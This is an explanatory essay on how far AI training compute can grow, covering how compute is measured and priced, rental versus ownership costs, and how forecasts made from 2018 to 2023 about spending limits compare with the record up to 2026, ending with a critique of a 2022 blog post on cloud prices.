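# How far AI training compute can grow: cloud prices and the cost of building dedicated supercomputers

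## How training compute is measured, bought and priced

Nobody yet knows how much computation can go into training a single AI model in future. A developer can rent the machines or build them, and either the rental price or the cost of building could set the limit.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until that output fits a large body of examples. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Developers run it on chips that do enormous numbers of these operations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. In AI, "compute" means the computation and, loosely, the machines that supply it.

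### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The speed of a chip or machine is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). At the same speed, training on it for three months uses three times as much compute as training for one month.

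The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore come with a formula for estimating it:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve.

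A training run on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100, so 10,000 of them have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed they would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (7.776 million seconds), and the run would achieve 40% of this.

No training run reaches full speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual speed for language models at 20% to 60% of full speed, and the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. The example is therefore ordinary in speed and length, but its total compute is large by recent standards. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects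 data on AI development, estimates 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra (2023).

Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can estimate training compute another way. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Erben and colleagues apply this to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which would take about 68 days to perform that many operations at 40% of peak speed, so the two methods are consistent. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the results can differ by up to a factor of two.

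Training compute usually means the compute used in the final training run alone. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), is that researchers seldom publish what they spent on experiments and failed attempts. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) took the compute for a model's whole development to be 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. In March 2026 Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of research compute spending at all three companies it could examine, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. To develop a model, a company must therefore be able to afford a good deal more than the final run.

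### Renting, leasing and owning

The simplest way to get compute is on-demand rental. A cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and sells time on them, charges by the chip-hour, and the customer can stop at any moment. The provider bears the cost of hours when the chips go unrented. Under a reserved contract, the customer commits to a number of chips for months or years, usually at a lower hourly price, and pays whether or not it uses them.

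A customer with enough work can lease a whole machine. The provider still owns the chips and runs the building, but may have designed the machine around that customer's needs. A developer can instead own the machine, paying for the chips, buildings and power supply itself. Accountants class this spending as capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets), and the developer bears the loss if the machine stands idle or ages faster than expected. The developer also faces a lead time, the wait from the decision to build to the first use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives about two years as the time to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt.

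A bespoke supercomputer is a machine built for one user's workload. The user may own it or lease all of it, so "cloud or bespoke" is a different choice from "rent or own". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats a machine's owner and the developer who trains on it as separate things to estimate. Published hourly prices are a poor guide to what the largest developers pay because, as Cottier and colleagues point out, these developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

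Comparing the options takes a few more terms. The cloud premium is the rental price of some amount of compute divided by what the same compute costs an owner. The break-even budget is the cloud bill above which building or buying a machine is cheaper than renting. Both depend heavily on utilisation, the share of hours in which an owned machine does useful work. An owner whose machine stands idle half the time pays about twice as much hardware cost per useful hour. (Engineers also use "utilisation" for the fraction U in the formula, which is about speed while a run is in progress, not about idle hours.)

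### What a run costs the owner of the machine

A training run uses up only a small part of a machine's useful life. When the run ends, the owner still has the chips and can use them to train another model, run experiments or serve customers. The amortised cost of a run is the share of the purchase price proportional to how much of the machine's useful life the run took.

Cottier and colleagues work this out from the rate at which hardware loses value. Newer chips do more per dollar, so an old chip is worth less each year even if nothing breaks. They set the rate r at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after one year. The hardware part of the cost is then

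amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and r × ln 10 comes to 0.32.

The example run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000 for a new H100, the chips cost $300 million to buy. The formula assigns about $24 million of that, or 8%, to the run. If the chips are a year old when the run starts, the amount drops to about $17 million. Servers, networking and electricity cost extra. A renter pays the hourly price times the number of chip-hours, so each additional dollar per chip-hour adds $21.6 million to the bill.

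The gap is even wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost, including energy, was $40 million. Across the models in their data, the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the amortised cost. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2018, when it said it thought the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, but that the amortised cost was much lower.

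The amortised cost is the relevant figure for an established owner deciding whether one more run is worth the money. A newcomer who wants to own the machine has to find the $800 million first. The amortised cost covers only the hours the run uses, so it assumes that the machine is put to good use the rest of the time. An owner who trains one model and then leaves the machine idle has in effect paid the full price for that one model.

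### Spending and price-performance

Price-performance is the computation that one dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. Multiply it by the dollars spent and the result is the training compute. Over any period, then,

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

with each growth expressed as a factor. This holds by definition, for renters and owners alike, as long as spending and price-performance refer to the same kind of cost.

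Suppose a developer spends $10 million on every training run while price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. After five years, its runs will use 1.4⁵ = 5.4 times as much compute. If they grew by a factor of 5 a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models (the largest of their time), they would use 5⁵ = 3,125 times as much, and the developer could make up the difference only by spending more.

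| Year | Compute on a fixed $10 million | Compute growing 5 times a year | Spending needed for that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $10 million |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5 | $36 million |
| 2 | 2.0 | 25 | $128 million |
| 3 | 2.7 | 125 | $456 million |
| 4 | 3.8 | 625 | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3,125 | $5.8 billion |

The factor of 1.4 is a round number, and slightly faster progress in chips would not change the conclusion. Epoch AI's latest analysis, based on the chips sold in each quarter between 2023 and the end of 2025, estimates that price-performance grew by a factor of 1.49 a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. At 1.49, the fixed budget buys 7.3 times as much compute after five years, and at 1.66 it buys 12.6 times as much. The improvement was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled within a year as buyers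 moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

Estimates of the growth in training compute have come down since the first one. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that compute was growing by roughly a factor of 10 a year, based on only about fifteen models. In 2022, Epoch AI used more than 120 models and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is a factor of about 4 a year. Its later analysis, with data up to May 2024, found a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Epoch AI's current estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

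Most of this growth came from using more chips for longer. Epoch AI broke down the trend since 2018 by the terms of the formula and found that the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41, with perhaps a small gain in the fraction of peak speed. Together, the first two multiply the chip-hours per run by about 2.6 a year, and a renter pays for every chip-hour. An owner can lengthen runs without buying more chips, but cannot keep doing so for many more years. Erben and colleagues report the view that runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year.

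Direct estimates of cost confirm that higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, but they disagree on how fast spending has risen. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain in chips' compute per dollar, a factor of 1.49, gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts only in 2023. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive known run rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, which is only about a doubling each year.

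The compute record has the same oddity. As of July 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute of GPT-4, which works out to growth of about 2.6 times a year from GPT-4 to July 2026, well short of 5 times a year. It is impossible to tell from public data whether growth at the very top has slowed or the largest recent runs are missing from the record, since few leading developers publish enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

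Cloud providers quote a price per chip-hour, so the price of a FLOP also depends on how much work the chip does in that hour. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. It does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that hour, so $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. If a newer chip rents for $4 an hour but does four times the work, the price of a FLOP halves. Purchase prices have followed the same pattern for years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance.

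When the rent on an H100 rises, as it did in 2026, a customer who stays on H100s pays more for each FLOP, however good the newer chips are. The growth of 1.49 times a year is based on purchase prices or, for Google's and Amazon's chips, on what those companies pay their manufacturers. Renters benefit only as far as providers pass the improvement on.

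## 2018 to 2023: estimates of when spending would have to stop rising

When training compute grows faster than chips improve, developers have to spend more on each run, until they can no longer afford the increase. Between 2018 and 2023, several researchers tried to estimate when that would happen, using similar methods. They took the cost of the largest training run so far, estimated how fast that cost was rising, chose a sum that no company or government would exceed, and calculated when the cost would reach it. Their estimates range from 2022 to the 2040s. Most assumed a similar limit, around 1% of US GDP, and the dates differ mainly because the researchers used different growth rates.

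### The trend reported in 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind published in 2017, had taken 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months (OpenAI later changed this to 3.4), or grew a little over tenfold a year.

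OpenAI saw several reasons for the trend to last some years longer. Start-ups were designing chips specially for AI, and some of them claimed large gains in computation per watt within a year or two. Researchers had found several ways to spread one training run over more chips but had not yet combined them. Most of the computing done with neural networks went into serving users, so companies could justify buying far more chips, which they could also use for training. Spending also seemed to have room to grow, since the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency, but it thought "absolute limits remain far away".

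Spending was far below these limits but could reach them fairly soon if it grew tenfold a year. A trillion dollars is 200,000 times $5 million, an increase that would take a little over five years at that rate.

### Carey's calculation

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out the date with more care. His method comes down to one formula:

years left = log₁₀(limit ÷ present cost) ÷ (g − p)

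Here g is the growth of compute and p the growth of price-performance, both in orders of magnitude a year. The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases in cost left before the limit. The difference g − p is the number of tenfold increases in cost each year, because better chips offset part of the growth in compute.

Carey put the present cost at $10 million, his rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero including the experiments before the final run. He based this partly on a statement by DeepMind's chief executive that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, though other projects also used it. His other evidence was the price of renting the same chips, which would also have been about $35 million at Google's public rate. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that.

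He set two limits on spending. A company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak and twice the share NASA took during the Apollo programme. He assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 years (the long-run trend) to 12 years (the recent trend), so p lies between 0.25 and 0.083.

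In the footnotes, Carey mistakenly set g to 0.969, the number of years that a tenfold rise takes. The correct value is the reciprocal, 1.032 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling every 3.5 months means 3.43 doublings a year, and each doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude. The mistake is easy to miss because both values are close to 1. With the right value, a government has 4.30 ÷ (1.032 − 0.083) = 4.5 years if chips improve slowly and 4.30 ÷ (1.032 − 0.25) = 5.5 years if they improve quickly.

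| | Carey's footnotes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cost, orders of magnitude a year | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| Years until a company reaches $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Years until a government reaches $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Extra years if special hardware makes compute 1,000 times cheaper | 3.4 to 4.2 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. The corrected range is 3.5 to 9.3 years, so his conclusion still holds. With July 2018 as the starting point, companies would have become unable to afford the trend during 2022, and the US government between early 2023 and early 2024, unless special hardware prolonged it. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a US House of Representatives committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware.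 Carey called this bold. On the corrected figures, even the government might have been unable to afford the trend before the five years were up.

If the starting cost or the limit is wrong by a factor of ten, the formula's date moves by only 1.1 to 1.3 years. The date is much more sensitive to growth, since halving g lengthens the government's 4.5 to 5.5 years to 10 to 16.

Carey also asked how much compute the trend would lead to before it stopped. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the median estimate. He expected the largest training run to reach it within 3.5 years, by early 2022.

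Some people, Brockman among them, took the 2018 trend as a reason to expect very capable AI soon. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could support the opposite view. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and growth that fast would reach physical and financial limits sooner. He pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually see rapidly rising research spending as a sign of trouble. Garfinkel allowed for one good counter-argument, which was that if some fixed amount of compute were nearly enough for human-like abilities, faster growth would lead to those abilities sooner. He doubted anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

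His reasoning also means that if the growth rate turned out to be lower than OpenAI's figure, each increase in compute would have produced more progress than the trend implied, and compute could keep growing for longer.

### The trend had already stopped

The growth rate did turn out to be lower. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020, less than twice as much. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled about nine times in that period. By early 2021, a run would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 to return to the trend line, which would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

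AlphaGo Zero was also unusually expensive for its time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), no training run cost more until about four years later. OpenAI's comparison therefore ended on an outlier, which made growth look faster than it was. If the comparison ends with GPT-3 instead, compute grew about 600,000-fold in eight years, doubling every five months.

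Growth stalled for reasons unrelated to the limits Carey had calculated. The largest training run at that point cost about $10 million, 1/2,000 of what he thought a company could afford. He had warned that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people hoped.

The 3.4-month doubling nevertheless remained in use. In *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) extended it forward to see when the cost would become absurd. They wrote that the doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. But by their own figures, GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line predicted for the largest model at the time of its release. They noted this shortfall later in the brief and suggested that a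 slowdown might already have begun.

They used Google's cloud prices. At the advertised top speed of Google's TPU v3 chip, $450 bought 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. They chose low prices and assumed perfect efficiency to avoid exaggerating the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the real cost. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the largest run would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, by October 2022. It would pass the cost of the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, a year of the Apollo programme (scaled to today's economy) in October 2024, and the GDP of the United States in June 2026.

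Lohn and Musser found little sign that compute had become cheaper in recent years. Amazon's cloud prices for GPUs had not changed since at least 2017, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more computation per dollar than the V100 of 2017. But the chip comparison used 32-bit arithmetic. Developers had moved to less precise number formats, in which newer chips trained models two to three times faster than in 2017.

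The price trend made little difference to the date because cost was growing about tenfold a year in this projection. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027, still less than a year later than June 2026.

Lohn and Musser also considered the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each one lasted three years. On those figures, by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every chip in every data centre, running continuously for all three years. The estimate of 35 million was crude because it assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's chips matched their share of its revenue. Data-centre chips cost more than most others, so the true number was probably lower, as Lohn and Musser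 recognised. Even ten times as many chips would have delayed the date by only a year.

They also doubted that developers could keep adding chips to a single run. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor, and each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, occupied 280 GPUs. Those GPUs have to exchange results constantly, which can slow the calculation. Some experts questioned whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips.

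Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, but it had already broken when they wrote. They also expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. That prediction did badly. As a thought experiment, their brief described a GPT-4 with a hundred times the parameters of GPT-3, which would take 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4, which OpenAI released a little over a year later, took about half that much compute, some 65 times what GPT-3 had used.

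### Slower growth and later dates

In 2022 the researchers who had measured the six-month doubling reran Carey's calculation with that rate (0.60 orders of magnitude a year) instead of the 3.5-month doubling. They considered three scenarios and judged the most pessimistic one to be by far the most likely.

| Scenario | Years for compute to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from special hardware | Years the trend can last | Weight |
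|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress in chips | 12 | almost none | about 8 | 75% |
| Moderate progress | 7 | about 3 | about 12 | 20% |
| Fast progress | 4 | about 6 | about 18 | 5% |

Carey's original values of $10 million and $200 billion reproduce these figures. In the first scenario, 4.30 ÷ (0.602 − 0.083) gives 8.3 years. The weighted average of the three scenarios is a little over nine years, which takes the trend to about 2031, whereas Carey's corrected range for a government ended in early 2024. Almost all of this delay comes from using a different growth rate.

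The same researchers simulated compute growing at the fast rate for a while, with growth then gradually slowing to roughly Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. Their median for the largest training run was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. They offered these figures as projections of past trends and did not claim they were good predictions.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her model included a forecast of the most that anyone would spend on a final training run. She thought the most expensive run in a published paper had cost about $1 million, and that some unpublished ones might have cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected spending to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions of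 dollars by about 2040. Large technology companies already had around $100 billion each in cash and could borrow several times that.

She based the ultimate limit on large government projects. She inferred from the Manhattan Project and Apollo that a country could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI would be worth more, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, which left 1% of one year's GDP for the run itself. The limit grows with GDP, at about 3% a year in her model.

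Cotra spent most of her effort on estimating how much compute transformative AI would need, and relatively little on spending and prices. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects mainly that she entered her estimates of spending and prices as single numbers. Her final range of dates therefore did not reflect how uncertain they were. This matters because the starting cost might be wrong by a factor of ten and the doubling time by a factor of two.

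Others expected far less spending than she did. In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Their forecasts implied that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years. GPT-4, released five months after the tournament closed, had an amortised cost of about $40 million.

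Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate of the period in January 2023. It calculated the hardware cost of the final run for 124 models published between 2009 and 2022. To do this it divided each model's training compute by the compute that a dollar's worth of hardware would deliver in two years of use at 35% of peak speed. The cost had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. The most expensive run was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. The limit was again 1% of US GDP, now $233 billion, and simple extrapolation reaches it in

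2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2032

where 11.37 and 6.51 are the logarithms of the limit and of Minerva's cost.

The headline estimate was later, at 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. It started from a cost of $380 million in 2025 and used a growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 60%) a year. The slower growth delays the date by much more than the higher starting cost brings it forward.

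The lower growth rate was partly a matter of judgement. For the 25 largest-scale models since late 2015, the measured growth was 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.49 for all 124 models. Combining the two samples gave 0.39, a rate at which spending would reach the limit in about 2035. Ben Cottier, who wrote the report, thought this possible but less likely than not. He reduced the rate by a quarter, to 0.3, which gave an estimate of 2036 from a starting cost of $200 million. He then reduced it again, to 0.2, mainly out of respect for Cotra's view that growth would slow after 2025. He described both reductions as intuitive.

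AlphaGo Zero also distorted this estimate, but in the opposite direction. It came last in OpenAI's 2018 comparison, which made growth look too fast. In the sample of large-scale models it came near the beginning, so later models seemed to use little compute by comparison and growth looked too slow. Epoch AI tested how much the AlphaGo programs affected the growth rate in the full set of models. Growth was 0.44 orders of magnitude a year from September 2015 onwards, and 0.58 from late October 2017 onwards, after the last AlphaGo program.

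### How the forecasts compare with the record to 2026

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive known training run rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, so the 2026 figure is around $400 million. The largest run with a compute estimate was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Forecast | Assumed growth | Limit and date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
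|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute grows 10 to 11 times a year | No date; "several more years", with $1 trillion a year spent on hardware | The largest run's compute less than doubled between 2017 and 2020 |
| Carey, 2018 (corrected) | Cost grows 6 to 9 times a year | $20 billion in 2022; $200 billion in 2023 or early 2024 | Most expensive known run: about $400 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025, then a doubling every two years | 1% of GDP, from about 2040 | Cost below her 2025 figure, but doubling about every year |
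| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Cost grows about 10 times a year | US GDP between June 2026 and May 2027 | Largest known run: about one ten-thousandth of the compute on the trend line |
| Carey's method with a six-month doubling, 2022 | Compute grows 4 times a year | $200 billion in about 2030, 2034 or 2040 | Largest known run close to the projection |
| Epoch AI, 2023, simple extrapolation | Cost grows 3.1 times a year | $233 billion in 2032 | Forecast for mid-2026: about $300 million |
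| Epoch AI, 2023, adjusted | Cost grows 1.6 times a year from $380 million in 2025 | $233 billion in 2040 (2033 to 2062) | Forecast for mid-2026: about $760 million |

OpenAI, Carey, and Lohn and Musser all overestimated how fast training compute would grow. From AlphaGo Zero to the record run as of July 2026, it grew by an average of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, well under half the rate they used. Carey expected a run to reach his milestone of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2022, but more than four years later the record run, Grok 4, was still slightly short of it.

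His assumption about chips was sound. Price-performance grew by a factor of 1.49 a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, compute becomes ten times cheaper in just under six years, which is within his range of 4 to 12 years. No known training run has come near his spending limits, so they remain untested.

Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about chips. When compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, it doubles in about 21 months, slightly faster than in their most favourable case. But with training costs rising as fast as they assumed, this would have delayed the point at which spending had to stop rising by only a month or two. Their use of cloud prices also mattered little, because renting changes the size of the bill but hardly affected how fast it grew over those years. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs since 2016 had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year when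 they counted the owner's hardware and energy, and by 2.5 when they used rental prices.

Cotra made two errors that partly offset each other. Her starting point of $1 billion in 2025 was too high, at least for known runs. Epoch AI suggested in 2023 that it was about ten times too high. Her growth rate after 2025 looks too low so far, though a year and a half is a short time to judge a forecast that runs to 2040.

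The projection based on a six-month doubling has been the most accurate. Its simulated median for mid-2026 is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. To match the projection through 2030, the largest training run would have to grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, but the largest known run has grown by a factor of only about 2.6 a year since GPT-4.

Epoch AI's simple extrapolation is somewhat below the $400 million and its adjusted estimate is nearly double that, but costs are so uncertain that neither is clearly wrong. Minerva's $3.27 million is the only input that looks mistaken, and the report itself notes that it may be too low. Less than a year later, GPT-4 cost about twelve times as much, though part of that jump is probably due to a difference in method. The eight-year gap between 2032 and 2040 depends on whether spending growth slows, and the data up to 2026 cannot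 settle that.

All these comparisons use the cost of a run. A company that has to buy the machine first is much closer to Carey's limit of $20 billion, which is only 25 times the $800 million cost of GPT-4's hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025. Training costs grew faster, partly because each run uses its machine for longer than the last and partly because training costs include research staff's pay. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found, hardware costs would rise from $800 million in 2023 to $20 billion in about 2028.

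## March 2022: the argument that cloud prices limit growth and that building needs a very large budget

Carey and those who followed him asked how much anyone would pay for a training run, while Derek M. Jones looked at how researchers get the computation. His article on the blog Shape of Code, *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022), argues that people who rent computers can train larger models only as fast as cloud prices fall, and that building a machine is worthwhile only for those with about £100 million to spend. The claim about renting is sound for anyone on a fixed budget, but the companies that train the largest models do not have fixed budgets. The £100 million is a round figure, and the article gives no calculation for it.

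### Three ways of getting compute

Jones used data from a recent paper, apparently the study in which Epoch AI found that compute had doubled every six months since 2010. He had a date, an estimate of training compute and a parameter count for 106 of the models. He sorted them into three periods according to how he thought their developers had obtained the compute.

In the do-it-yourself period (18 models), researchers used a university computer, desktop machines or a cluster they had built themselves. The cloud period (74 models) followed the launch of Amazon's cloud service in 2006, after which anyone with a credit card could rent a large amount of computing without queueing for a university machine. Jones saw a distinct rise in training compute from around 2008. In the bespoke period (14 models), he supposed, developers had enough money that building a supercomputer was cheaper than renting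 one. They could also design the machine for its intended work.

He gave three causes for the fast growth of the cloud period. Cloud prices fell exponentially, so the same money bought more compute each year. Researchers won larger grants because funders had come to see the subject as important. Some researchers also made deals with cloud providers to use otherwise idle capacity.

From this he drew several conclusions about the future:

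- The cost of building a bespoke system caps the growth of cloud use.
- Below that cap, growth will depend on how fast cloud prices fall, because grants are unlikely to keep rising substantially.
- Building is more cost-effective for large tasks if the developer has about £100 million, plus about £10 million a year for electricity.
- The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is probably a good guide to how fast bespoke machines will improve, and its growth seems to be slowing.
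- Hardware failures set the final maximum, because a large enough machine spends much of its time recovering from errors.

Pilz and colleagues later measured the growth of AI supercomputers directly, which is a better test than the Top500. Jones thought AI was still far from the limit set by failures, since supercomputer users ran calculations for months and the largest AI models needed only days. He estimated that GPT-3 would take a few days to train on one of the world's eight fastest machines, which was slightly optimistic. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured speed of 113 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 3,360 chips of Nvidia's Selene supercomputer. At that speed, GPT-3 would take nine or ten days.

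### Fixed budgets and growing ones

The cost of building a supercomputer limits how much a developer will spend on the cloud, but not how fast that spending grows before it reaches the limit. Jones's threshold of £100 million, about $130 million at the time, was about 28 times the $4.6 million or so that training GPT-3 would have cost at cloud prices. If spending on a single run tripled every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI found for 2009 to 2022, it would take about three years to reach the threshold, and training compute would grow much faster than prices fell during that time. After that, the developer would build its own machine and could keep increasing its training compute.

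The claim that cloud prices limit growth depends on budgets staying flat, because only then must compute grow no faster than price-performance. But two of Jones's three causes, larger grants and deals for spare capacity, are unrelated to list prices. He gave no reason for thinking that grants were unlikely to keep rising substantially, and he did not discuss company budgets.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to increased spending. On its figures up to 2022, cost grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and compute by about 0.6, so cheaper hardware accounts for about a sixth of the growth. On a flat budget, compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year instead of 4. It is also doubtful that cloud prices fell exponentially in the later years. Lohn and Musser found that Amazon's GPU prices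 had been flat for years. Renters therefore got more for their money mainly by switching to newer chips.

Jones's reasoning fits a university group, which cannot triple its grant every year and, if it rents, gets only the improvement the cloud provider passes on. But the largest models came from companies. Epoch AI cites rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It also cites a report that Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, which OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's cloud. That is nearly four times the sum at which Jones thought building became worthwhile. A developer with a private deal with a provider, Jones's third cause, can evidently go well past his threshold without building its own supercomputer.

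Renters can also be limited by the availability of GPUs. During the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, an analyst quoted by Epoch AI said that cloud users who had once found GPUs available were now waiting in a queue for them, though this evidence is anecdotal.

### The £100 million and the missing maximum

Jones did not explain where the £100 million figure came from. A break-even budget depends on the rental price, the life of the machine and its utilisation, and he gave none of these. He may not have meant a break-even point at all. He may have meant that a supercomputer costs about that much, and that those who can afford one get cheaper computation.

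Jones also left out an option between renting and building, which is to buy chips and put them in someone else's data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* places renting below $30 million of investment in compute, buying GPUs between $30 million and $1 billion, and constructing a data centre at around $3 billion. Jones's figure is well within the range for buying GPUs. But these ranges describe what a developer has to wait for at each level of investment, not which option is cheapest, so they support his figure only loosely.

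The figure is also hard to reconcile with his 14 bespoke models. None of the training costs known at the time came near £100 million, and GPT-3's was less than a twentieth of that. None of these models alone would have justified building a machine. The owner would have needed plenty of other work for it, which is easy for Google to find but hard for a start-up.

Jones began his article by asking how much compute, at most, might be available to train models in the coming years. The next day he posted a link to it on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter, wunan, pointed out that he never answers this question. *[Linkpost] Growth in FLOPS used to train ML models* (2022) shows no reply to the comment.

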